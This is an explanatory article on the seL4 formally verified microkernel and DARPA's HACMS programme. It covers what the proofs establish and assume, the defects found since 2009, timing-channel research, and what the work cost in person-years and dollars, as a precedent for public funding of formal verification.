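# The seL4 verified kernel and DARPA's HACMS programme as a precedent for publicly funding formal verification

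## What are seL4 and HACMS?

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of the software that runs a computer. It is small, at roughly 10,000 lines of code, and it owes its fame to a single result. On 29 July 2009 researchers at NICTA, a research centre that the Australian government funded, finished a mathematical proof that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. It was the first operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that reached down to the code itself.

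HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a research programme run from 2012 to 2017 by DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US Department of Defense. Its researchers used seL4 and other verified software to rebuild drones, a helicopter and army ground vehicles so that hackers could not take them over. DARPA hired professional hackers to test whether the rebuilt vehicles could withstand attack.

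seL4 is several years older than HACMS and was a main motivation for it, according to Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators. He wrote this on his blog, microkerneldude, in *Clarification on seL4 media reports* (2014), after some news reports that year described seL4 as a product of HACMS. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, write in *The HACMS program* that the existence of two verified programs, seL4 and the French compiler CompCert, was "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund the work. (A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for the processor.) Australian public money had already paid for seL4's original proof, and DARPA then paid mainly to extend seL4 and to build systems on top of it.

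### Why a kernel bug is worse than other bugs

A processor runs software in at least two modes. In user mode, a program can reach only the memory and devices it has permission to use, and the hardware enforces this limit. In privileged mode there is no such limit. The kernel is the software that runs in privileged mode. It starts and stops programs, divides the memory among them and carries messages between them. If a word processor crashes, the damage normally stays inside that program. The hardware does not confine the kernel in this way, so, as *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2010) puts it, "every single bug can potentially cause arbitrary damage". An intruder who can exploit a kernel bug may be able to read or change anything on the machine, however well written the other programs are.

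Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, which leaves many places for such bugs. The usual rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, and even with a generous allowance for better programming, he estimates thousands of faults in each system. A public list of vulnerabilities shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux alone.

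A microkernel reduces the amount of privileged code that an attacker can target. Only the functions that cannot work anywhere else run in privileged mode, and the rest, including file systems, network software and device drivers, run as ordinary programs in user mode. The idea dates from the 1970s, but microkernels long had a bad reputation because a program had to send messages through the kernel to another program just to read a file, and the messages were slow. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke showed with a kernel called L4 that these messages could be ten to twenty times faster than in other microkernels of the day, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*. seL4 is a descendant of L4, and its designers aimed to make it at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels then available.

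A microkernel is supposed to provide isolation, the guarantee that one software component can affect or read another only through permitted channels. seL4 represents permissions as tokens called capabilities, and a component without a capability for a piece of memory cannot access it. For example, a drone's main computer might run both the camera software, which includes a complete copy of Linux with all its bugs, and the software that decides which radio commands are genuine. With isolation, an intruder who takes over the camera software controls only the camera.

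That holds only while the kernel itself is sound, and small kernels have bugs too. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels. But at 10,000 lines, the kernel was also small enough to make a proof about all of it feasible.

### How a proof differs from a test

Klein and colleagues illustrate the difference with one line of code in the programming language C. It takes two whole numbers, x and y, and divides x by y if x is smaller, or y by x otherwise. Suppose a tester tries x = 4 and y = 2, which runs the second division, then x = 8 and y = 16, which runs the first. Both tests produce an answer, and every part of the code has now run at least once, which many projects would accept as full coverage. Yet the program still divides by zero in the first division when x = −1 and y = 0, and in the second when x =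 0 and y = −1.

A good tester would think to test division by zero. Fewer would think of another failure, which the article does not list. The most negative number that an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold is −2,147,483,648. Dividing it by −1 gives a result one larger than the largest number that fits, and the C language does not define what happens next. Testing every pair of numbers is impractical, because it would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second.

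A proof covers all the pairs at once. In the first branch, x is smaller than y, and the division is safe only if y is not zero. The first fact does not guarantee the second, since x could be −1 and y could be 0, so the attempted proof fails exactly where the bug is. If both numbers must be greater than zero, neither divisor can be zero or −1, so none of the failures can occur in any of the more than four billion billion cases.

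Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real programs. It produces a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program satisfies a stated property for every possible input. For seL4, that property comes from a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a program is supposed to do. A specification for the little fragment might be "given two positive numbers, return the smaller divided by the larger, rounded down". seL4's specification describes the effect of each operation that a program can request from the kernel, but it often leaves the method open. For example, when the kernel has to choose which task runs next, the specification permits any task that is ready to run, and the code determines which one. A program has functional correctness if its code does only what its specification allows. The NICTA team proved this property for seL4 in 2009.

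The proof came to 200,000 lines, too many for anyone to check by eye. The team wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software in which people (or, more recently, AI systems) write proofs and which checks that each step follows from what is already there. Only a small, separable part of Isabelle does the final checking, so a sceptic can examine that part instead of reading the 200,000 lines. The sceptic should also examine the proof's assumptions, such as correct hardware, because the guarantee does not cover them.

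### From a pilot project to 2026

The work began in 2004 as a pilot project, when the kernel specialists Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone teamed up with Gerwin Klein, a specialist in proofs. Elphinstone led the design and Klein the verification. Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so the team first stated hundreds of theorems, marked each one "sorry", and divided up the proofs. Their rough measure of progress was the number of sorries left, which could rise as the work turned up new things to prove, but reached zero on 29 July 2009.

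DARPA took an interest because vehicles, medical devices and industrial plants by then contained networked computers, and researchers had begun to break into them. In 2011 one group showed that it could take over a car's software in several ways without touching the car, including with a doctored song on a CD. The remedies used for office computers did not transfer well. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), the slides from a briefing for would-be contractors on 21 February, says that a third of the vulnerabilities were in security software, and that a patch for a vehicle may need a long round of approval or a recall. The slides also list seL4 among existing verified systems, as evidence that the new programme was feasible.

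HACMS was planned as three phases of 18 months each. DARPA's *HACMS*, the programme's official description, defines the goal, "high assurance", as software that is functionally correct and satisfies appropriate safety and security properties. Work started in August 2012 with one team for aircraft and another for ground vehicles. The NICTA group belonged to both and was responsible for the operating-system layer. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the group's own record of the project, lists this work as further proofs about seL4, support for running other operating systems on top of it, time limits for its operations, and tools for assembling larger systems from separate components.

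The table gives the main organisations in the story.

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| NICTA | Australian research centre that designed seL4 and proved it correct |
| Data61 | Part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency; the later name of NICTA, and founder of the seL4 Foundation |
| UNSW Sydney | University that now houses Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4 |
| DARPA | US defence research agency that conceived and funded HACMS |
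| Rockwell Collins | Prime contractor for the HACMS aircraft; built tools for analysing system designs with the University of Minnesota |
| Galois | US software company that wrote new flight-control code and the programming languages for it |
| Boeing | Supplier of the helicopter, whose engineers rebuilt its software |

seL4 was proprietary for its first five years as a verified kernel. The defence company General Dynamics owned it by 2014, and according to the seL4 Foundation's own history, this held back its use. On 29 July 2014, General Dynamics and NICTA released the code and the proofs as open source.

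The release brought seL4 close to being a public good. One person can use a public good, such as street lighting, without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude those who have not paid. A supplier can charge only a few of the people who benefit, so it has reason to supply less than the total benefit to society would justify, which economists call underprovision. A proof about open-source code fits the definition of a public good well, since a second user adds nothing to the cost of the proof and a company can rely on it without having contributed. Before July 2014, seL4 was further from being a public good because its owner could still refuse a licence.

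HACMS ended in April 2017 with a final demonstration in Sterling, Virginia. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) describes the programme's best-known test, held in Arizona two months earlier. A Boeing helicopter flew its course by itself, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious software attacked its mission computer without disturbing the flight. Some work that people associate with HACMS finished later. The seL4 Foundation's history places the proof for 64-bit Intel processors within the programme, but Heiser's blog post *10 years seL4 still the best still getting better* (2019) dates the proof's completion to July 2018.

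On 7 April 2020 the seL4 Foundation, a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, took over as the kernel's neutral steward. In 2021 the original team split up. The research group continued at UNSW Sydney, the leaders of the proof work founded a company called Proofcraft, and several other experts joined Kry10, which builds products on seL4.

The proofs are still growing in 2026. They apply only to particular combinations of processor and kernel options, called verified configurations, and each new configuration requires more proof work. In March Heiser listed two important gaps that have since narrowed or closed, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. By late July Proofcraft had proved the functional correctness of the version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, as cars do. That proof covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and one for 64-bit Arm is to follow.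 Later in the year the company completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors by proving that a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. The original restriction to a single processor core remains, although work on removing it is under way.

The proofs do not cover all of seL4's code. The newest release, seL4 17.0.0, fixes faults in unverified configurations and follows an audit of the unverified code in verified ones. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems, and the Foundation recommends upgrading for security.

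## What was proved about seL4, and what was assumed?

The 2009 proof connects seL4's C code to its specification. Later proofs connect the specification to security properties that a customer would recognise, and the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. All of these proofs guarantee the kernel's behaviour only if the hardware and some unproved code behave as the researchers assumed. Anyone who relies on seL4 needs to know these assumptions as well as the conclusions, as a critical crash that the developers fixed in July 2026 shows.

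### Four descriptions of one kernel

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the proofs and describes the kernel at four levels of detail.

The abstract specification is the most general specification. It defines the format of every request and states its effect. The team proved functional correctness against this specification.

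The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. It began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate the prototype into Isabelle/HOL. Early on, developers connected the prototype to a simulated processor and ran real programs on it. An error in the translation from Haskell would not undermine the proof, which concerns only the translated text and the C code.

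Programmers then wrote the C code by hand, following the prototype. They could not ship the Haskell version, because Haskell programs need a support library much bigger than seL4 itself. Translating Haskell to C automatically would have made the proof easier, but the team wanted to tune the C for speed. Before proving anything about the C code, the researchers had to define mathematically what each construct of the language does to the computer's memory.

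The last level is the binary, the string of numbers that a compiler produces from the C code and that the processor executes.

### Refinement, with a small example

Each level refines the one above it, which means that every behaviour of the more detailed program is also a behaviour of the more abstract one. Write A for the abstract description and K for the detailed one. Let B(A) and B(K) be the sets of behaviours they can show, where a behaviour is a whole sequence of requests and visible results. Then K refines A when

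B(K) ⊆ B(A).

Nobody can check this by listing behaviours, since a kernel may run for years and the sequences have no maximum length. The usual method, forward simulation, reduces the problem to single steps. It needs a state relation R, which pairs states of K with the states of A that describe the same situation. Three things then need proof:

1. Every starting state of K has a partner among the starting states of A.
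2. If R(a, k) holds and K can step from k to k′, then A can step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, k′) holds.
3. Paired states look the same to the programs that run on the kernel.

The rest follows by induction. A can match any first step K takes, and the two end in paired states, so A can match the second step too, and so on. A crash counts as a step that A never takes, so a kernel that could crash would fail the second condition.

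In a simplified version of the operation that chooses which task runs next, tasks T1 and T3 are ready, and T2 is waiting for a message.

| Level | State before the operation | What the operation does | Task chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The set of ready tasks, {T1, T3} | Picks any member of the set | T1 or T3 |
| Executable specification | A queue, [T3, T1] | Takes the first task in the queue | T3 |
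| C code | A pointer "head" to T3's record in memory, which contains a pointer to T1's record | Copies "head" into "current" | T3 |

The top two levels are in paired states when the queue contains exactly the members of the set. The first task in the queue is then always a member of the set, so the abstract specification allows the same choice. This argument doesn't depend on T1 or T3, so it covers every possible queue. (If no task is ready, all three levels can run a task that does nothing.) The lower two levels are in paired states when following the pointers from "head" leads to the records of the queued tasks in the right order. Then "head" leads to the first task in the queue, so the C code chooses the task that the executable specification prescribes. Because refinement is transitive, the two results together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

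Now suppose another operation makes T1 wait for a message but, because of a bug, doesn't remove T1 from the queue. The set of ready tasks shrinks to {T3} while the queue is still [T3, T1], so the two states no longer match and the proof of that operation fails. The failed proof reveals the bug in the operation that contains it, even though the harm would have appeared later, when the kernel tried to run a task that was not ready.

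Most of the work consists of proving statements known as Hoare triples, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A triple has the form {P} C {Q}, where C stands for a command in any programming language. In words: if condition P is true before C runs, then condition Q is true afterwards. For the scheduling example one could write

{some task is ready} choose the next task {the current task is ready}.

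The abstract specification satisfies this triple and allows every behaviour of the C code, so the C code satisfies the triple too. The practical benefit of refinement is that researchers can prove a property of this kind about the short, clean specification without having to prove it again for the code.

In practice the hard part is the invariants, conditions that have to stay true throughout the kernel's operation. If the real queue is a chain of records with pointers in both directions, one invariant is that every backward pointer leads to the right record. The proof has to cover every function that writes through a pointer, not just the few that handle the queue, because any of them might damage the chain by accident. Klein and colleagues estimate that around 80% of the properties they proved in verifying the design concerned preserving invariants.

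The team designed the kernel to keep this manageable. Most operations have two phases. The first checks the request and the caller's permissions without changing anything, and the second carries out the request and never fails, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. In terms of triples, the first phase establishes the condition P that the second needs.

Interrupts, which devices use to signal the processor, needed similar care because an operation stopped halfway would leave data partly changed, which could cause errors in other operations. seL4 keeps interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, deals with the device and then restarts the operation, repeating its checks.

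Programs on a microkernel exchange messages constantly, so seL4 has a hand-tuned "fastpath" for the most common kind. The team verified this code separately, by proving that it gives exactly the same results as the kernel's ordinary code.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Functional correctness alone does not make a kernel secure, because a kernel could match its specification even if that specification let every program read all of memory. The team therefore proved three security properties of the specification, which also hold for the code by refinement. All three refer to a policy, in which the system's designer sets out what each program may do to each piece of memory or other resource.

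Integrity means that no program can change data without authorisation. In simplified form, if a step by program p takes the system from state s to state s′, then for every item x in the system

s(x) ≠ s′(x) implies that the policy allows p to write to x.

A companion result, authority confinement, shows that programs cannot acquire or pass on permissions beyond what the policy allows. Without it, the integrity result would offer little protection, because a program could obtain a permission the policy forbids and then use it.

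Confidentiality means that no program can learn information without authorisation. The theorem compares two imaginary runs of the same system. Suppose a drone's radio software holds a secret key, and the two runs differ only in that key. Whatever the radio software does with the key, everything the camera software can observe must be identical in both runs. The policy can also restrict information to one route, for example by letting secrets reach the network only through an encryption program.

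This property compares two runs, so an ordinary Hoare triple cannot express it, and refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the kernel pick any ready task, a kernel that picks T1 when a secret bit is 0 and T3 when it is 1 obeys the specification but still leaks the bit. For the result to apply to the code, the specification must settle such choices wherever a program could detect the outcome. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* points out that the theorem protects only programs that the designer has put in separate scheduling groups, or domains.

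Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. This version of the kernel can run whole guest operating systems on virtual processors, and it supports floating-point arithmetic. Both features keep data in physical registers, and the data may still be there when the next program runs. Barry (2026), a Proofcraft engineer, explained at that year's seL4 Summit that the proof had to account for this leftover data, which existing proof techniques did not cover.

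Availability means that no program can deny others the resources they are entitled to. For memory, this follows largely from the kernel's design. Heiser explains in *seL4* that the kernel has no memory pool of its own that a program could exhaust. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new task, must supply the memory from its own share. Time is harder to guarantee and requires the timing analysis described below.

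All these guarantees hold only if the designer sets up the system to match the policy. If the camera software receives a capability to the radio software's memory, seL4 will let it write there. To reduce this risk, the researchers wrote a program that reads a formal description of which components should hold which capabilities and sets up the system to match at startup. They proved that program correct too, although the Foundation lists the result only for one 32-bit Arm configuration.

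### From C code to machine code

In 2010 Klein and colleagues still listed the compiler's correctness among their assumptions in *seL4*. This was a large assumption because GCC, the compiler they used, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs, and because C is ambiguous enough that a line can have one meaning in the proof and another in the compiled code.

The team built a tool that checks the compiler's output for one particular program, because proving all of GCC correct would have been a far bigger job than proving seL4. The tool works out what the binary does from a formal model of the processor's instructions, then tries to prove that this refines the meaning the main proof gave to the C code. For Arm, the model came from the University of Cambridge, whose researchers had tested it extensively against real processors. If the compiler mistranslates seL4, the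 proof should fail. The tool relies partly on automatic solvers such as Z3, which offer somewhat less assurance than Isabelle, but users no longer have to trust the compiler.

The analysis of worst-case execution time also starts from the binary, and calculates an upper limit on how long the kernel can take over any request. This limit matters for systems such as a car's brake controller, which can't wait indefinitely for the kernel. The analysis is done outside Isabelle and uses a detailed model of one processor's timing. The first version, for an older Arm chip, went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser reports that his group has recently repeated the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V processors with open-source designs.

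The mixed-criticality (MCS) version of seL4 can limit how much processor time a program uses. For example, it can restrict a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, so that even a misbehaving driver leaves 80% of the processor's time for more important tasks.

### Which proofs apply to which processors

The table shows the position in late 2026. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with results the Foundation announced later that year. The dates for RISC-V come from Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*.

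| Processor and kernel version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with floating point or with support for guest operating systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (2026) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes (2021) | Yes (2021) | Yes (2021) |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |
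| MCS version, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes (2026) | No | No | No |
| MCS version, 32-bit or 64-bit Arm | In progress | No | No | No |

The label "formally verified" thus covers very different levels of assurance. On Intel machines, seL4 has a proof of functional correctness, but that proof excludes the fastpath, and the security theorems have not been proved. The RISC-V proofs are nearly complete, but the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists only one board for them, the HiFive Unleashed. According to slides in the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, 18 of 32 configurations were verified in 2024.

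No row covers a machine that uses several processor cores, as nearly all phones and laptops do. When two cores run kernel code at once, each can change data the other is using, so the one-step-at-a-time argument of forward simulation is no longer enough. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a proof for a multi-core design for the third quarter of 2028.

### What the proofs take for granted

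The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of assumptions. With the single-core restriction, they are as follows.

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts. A fault in the chip, tampering or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can invalidate any of the results.
- The kernel's assembly code is correct. These are instructions written directly for the processor, about 340 lines on Arm, and they mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel.
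- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper initial state. The team once proved an earlier version of this code correct against an executable specification, but the current proofs start after it has run.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and doing so has no effect on the kernel's own behaviour. Caches are small, fast stores for recently used data. The same assumption applies to the store of recent address translations.
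- Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is running. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but no machine has checked that the list of conditions is complete.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many network cards and disk controllers can write to memory without going through the processor.
- Only one processor core runs the kernel.
- Secrets leak only through channels that appear in the hardware model. This assumption applies to confidentiality alone, and the Foundation states openly that it is false, because the model leaves out timing.

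The assumption about devices matters because a driver for a device with direct access to memory can harm the kernel, even though seL4's drivers run in user mode. The driver can tell the device to write in the wrong place. Many processors have a unit that restricts where devices can write, but the verified configurations do not account for it. The theorems apply in full only if the drivers for these devices are also verified.

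The Foundation argues that a list of assumptions like this is a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small, specific matters instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is a fair point about the assembly and boot code, which the developers review by hand and which total about 1,540 lines, compared with some 10,000 verified lines. The argument is less persuasive for the hardware, because no customer can review the design of a commercial processor.

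The proof checker is a smaller worry because a separate, simple program can recheck Isabelle's proofs. The Foundation considers the assumptions much more likely to cause problems, and the record so far supports this.

### Timing channels

The false assumption about timing makes real attacks possible. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs, a Trojan that holds a secret and a Spy that should not receive it. They share no memory and no permitted channel, but the Trojan can still send the Spy a bit without either program breaking any rule in the policy. The Trojan runs first and sends a 1 by reading a lot of its own memory, which fills the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. The Spy then times its own work. If it runs slowly because its data is no longer in the cache, it has received a 1.

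In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues at UNSW Sydney and elsewhere proposed a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the large caches between the two programs. It cannot divide the small caches inside the core, so it wipes them whenever it switches from one program to the other. Wiping might take longer after some activities than others, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

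The obstacle is the hardware. Ge found that the Intel-type and Arm processors in the study had no instruction to wipe many of these internal stores, and some offered no way to switch the feature off, so some channels would stay open however much seL4 was improved. Sison's group now works with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform. It has an instruction that wipes the state inside the core and waits until a set time, and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear one by one. These instructions also make the proof easier. On older chips, software could only try to push out old data by loading new data, and proving that this works would require the manufacturer's exact rules for what the cache discards.

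The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) describes new mechanisms for sending messages in one direction without a timing leak in the other, and lists verifying them among the next steps. For now, seL4's confidentiality theorem does not rule out leaks to an attacker who can measure time.

### Defects since 2009

According to the Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since the 2009 proof, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. In the same period, people have found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation has an interest in this claim, but it publishes the defects, and outsiders have been looking for them too.

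There is similar evidence from CompCert, a verified C compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 Foundation quotes, describes the use of an automatic tool to search for errors in C compilers. After about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the tool had not found any errors that produced wrong code.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in multi-core Arm systems running guest operating systems, a combination with no proof. It also tightened some code for managing address translations after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a potential problem there. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another crash, which affected unverified Intel-type configurations from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. An engineer at Neutrality, which builds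 cloud software on seL4, found it.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) reports a critical crash on 32-bit Arm that affected verified configurations in all previous versions. A program could obtain a stale capability, meaning one for memory that the kernel had since removed from the program's address space. If the program then made a system call to clean the cache for that memory, the kernel tried to use an address that no longer mapped to any memory, and the whole system stopped. An attacker needed fairly broad permissions, which systems built with the two standard toolkits, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give to their components.

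The functional correctness proof remains valid despite this crash, because it assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, and here one of them did. That assumption holds only if the kernel uses those operations properly, and the kernel had failed to check whether the memory was still in use. People expect verification to catch an ordinary missing check like this, but it did not, because in the proof's model of the hardware a cache operation could not go wrong. The claim of zero defects in verified code is true in the Foundation's sense, but a verified system can still crash.

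A less serious fault in the same release involved an Arm processor register. With careful timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another had left there. This fault also affected verified configurations, including the 64-bit Arm version, which already had its integrity proof. Again, the fault did not invalidate the theorem, because the proofs assume that the kernel saves and restores such registers correctly when it switches between programs.

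The worst defect fixed in the release was in unverified code. On 64-bit x86 processors with virtual-machine support switched on, a malicious guest working with the program that managed it could make the kernel jump to an address the attacker chose, and so run any code with full privileges. The defect had been present since version 13.0.0. Work on the proofs for the MCS version uncovered some of the other defects that the release fixed.

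After that release, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover, partly in response to Anthropic's reports, and the fixes went into release 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation says the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about". By that description, none of the defects fixed contradicted a theorem either.

The pattern in these releases is strong evidence that the proofs do what their authors promised. It also suggests looking for the next bug in a verified system among the proofs' assumptions. Attackers will target those assumptions, which had received less systematic attention than the verified C code until the 2026 audit.

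### Is the specification right?

A common objection to formal verification is that a proof is only as good as its specification. If the specification contains a mistake, code that reproduces the mistake can still be proved correct. In the scheduling example, the abstract specification allows any ready task to run next, so a kernel that always chose T3 and left T1 waiting for ever would still be functionally correct.

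seL4's creators accept the point. Klein and colleagues write that verification can never fully establish that someone has built the right system, because the idea of "the right system" exists in people's heads and is not a formal one. Their reply is that one can narrow the gap. The security theorems are statements about the specification, and they are much closer to what a customer wants than a description of every kernel operation. If the specification had allowed one program to overwrite another's memory without permission, the integrity proof would have failed. The developers also run tests on verified code, to see whether the specified behaviour is what they had in mind.

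People who write programs on top of seL4 read the reference manual, not the specification or the theorems. The manual describes in English what each request to the kernel does, and Sison reports that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches those descriptions. This became a problem when colleagues verified the main loop of Microkit, because their proof needed Hoare triples about the kernel's operations, such as "if a signal is waiting, then after this call the program has received it and nothing else that it can see has changed". They had to assume these triples because the existing theorems did not supply them.

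Some of the missing triples are hard to prove. A program that calls Recv to wait for a signal may sleep through thousands of unrelated kernel operations before another program wakes it by calling Signal. The manual describes this as one action, but the specification describes each entry into the kernel separately. A proof has to connect the first step to the last and show that nothing in between disturbed the sleeping program. Sison found no earlier operating system verification that had attempted this for calls that wait on another program.

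Nobody has shown that the manual is wrong, and the missing facts are probably true, given how long people have used these calls. The cache crash supports the objection more strongly, because the formal model was wrong about the hardware and the mistake hid a bug through every earlier release. Even so, the objection does not favour testing over proof, since a tester also needs some idea of the right answer. By July 2026 Sison's group had almost finished the proofs for a few of the calls that Microkit needs, and planned to work through more of the manual.

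## What did the proof and the programme cost, and who paid?

Designing seL4 and proving its C code correct took about 25 person-years. At the team's own prices, that work cost between $3 million and $6 million, and the team credits Australian civil research funding in its papers. DARPA budgeted about $47 million for the first three fiscal years of HACMS, and the programme ran for longer than that.

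### Where the person-years went

Klein and colleagues give the fullest breakdown in their 2014 article.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel and writing the Haskell prototype | 2 |
| Writing the C code | 0.2 |
| Building proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |
| Preparing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
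| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total for the 2009 result | 22.7 |
| Verifying the fastpath | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Checking the binary against the C code | 2 |
| Formalising descriptions of capability layouts | 2 |

The kernel itself took relatively little work to develop. SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the length of the code, gives 4 person-years for software of this kind and size, and a team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 on Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the L4 family. Writing a prototype in Haskell first therefore seems to have saved work, and Klein and colleagues recommend it even to developers who don't plan to verify their code.

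The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, five times as much work as the kernel. Including the tools, which later projects can reuse, the proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel.

The total of 25 person-years comes from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The table's figure is 22.7, and the difference is probably exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, which Klein includes in his own count of 25 in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*.

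Klein and colleagues expect that a second kernel of this kind would take about 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for the proof, if the same team did the work. An organisation that had to train its own proof engineers should expect to pay more. Trustworthy Systems' figure of "less than 10" is much the same forecast with some margin.

The researchers measured some of these figures more carefully than others. For the fastpath, the security proofs and the capability descriptions, they went back and counted every contributor's effort week by week. They describe the other figures, including everything that makes up the best-known one, 22.7, as rough, conservative estimates. The recounts for integrity and confidentiality improved on the team's earlier conservative estimates.

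The later proofs took less work because functional correctness had already been proved. Integrity took 7.4 person-months, which the team thinks is about a tenth of what a proof directly about the C code would have needed. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, of which 18.5 went into removing choices in the specification that could have leaked a secret and updating the older proofs to match.

Verifying the design led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs. Testing and student projects found 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest, and the proof then exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes made in one place and forgotten in another, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Checking the binary took 2 person-years and found no genuine compiler error.

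Earlier attempts suggest that the seL4 proof cost little for what it achieved. In the 1970s a team at UCLA spent 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. The simplifications that made the proofs feasible also slowed the kernel about tenfold. After NICTA's success, Heiser told Computerworld that several larger and much better funded teams had been doing similar research.

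### How long is the proof?

The 2009 proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000 lines", probably because it leaves out libraries and tool-generated proofs.

The archive then grew with the kernel and its security theorems. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in their 2014 article, and Trustworthy Systems put the figure at around 500,000 for 2015. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported over 600,000 lines, including proofs about software running on top of the kernel. That total was more than a hundred times the size of the average entry in the main public archive of Isabelle proofs.

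One published number does not fit this sequence. Heiser mentioned a "quarter million lines of seL4 proof code" in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). He may have meant only part of the archive.

### From person-years to dollars

In the same post Heiser put the cost of designing, building and verifying seL4 at less than $400 per line of code. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, so the upper limit is

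8,700 × $400 = $3.48 million.

The team usually compares this with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. The team's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second highest, is $1,000 a line, which for seL4 would give

8,700 × $1,000 = $8.7 million.

Other publications by the same people give prices from $127 to $700 a line. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by General Dynamics and NICTA, gives a range of $200 to $400. Most of the differences arise because the figures count different work and imply different prices for a person-year. The last two columns below are calculated for 8,700 lines.

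| Source | Price per line | Work counted | Cost of 8,700 lines | Implied price of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | $700 | All 25 person-years | $6.1 million | $244,000 |
| Klein | Under $350 | The 12 spent on verifying the kernel itself | $3.0 million | $254,000 |
| Klein | About $230 | A repeat, at 8 to 10 | $2.0 million | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | $362 | Kernel, proof and tools, at 22.7 | $3.1 million | $139,000 |
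| Klein and colleagues | $127 | A repeat, at 8 | $1.1 million | $138,000 |

The $700 and $362 figures describe nearly the same work. They differ mainly because the cost of a year's labour fell from about $244,000 to about $139,000 between the two publications. The papers do not explain the change, though overheads or exchange rates might account for it. Person-years and local salaries would be a better starting point for budgeting a similar project.

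Heiser says his figure of under $400 leaves out one-off spending on tools and proof libraries, but the 2014 article he cites for it includes the 9 person-years spent on tools in its $362. Without them, the cost at the same labour price is about $220 a line. This is close to the $200 at the bottom of the white paper's range, which is an estimate for repeating the work with people who already have the techniques. The top of that range is a little low, since Potts and colleagues themselves report $362 a line for correctness and $78 for the security proofs, a total of $440.

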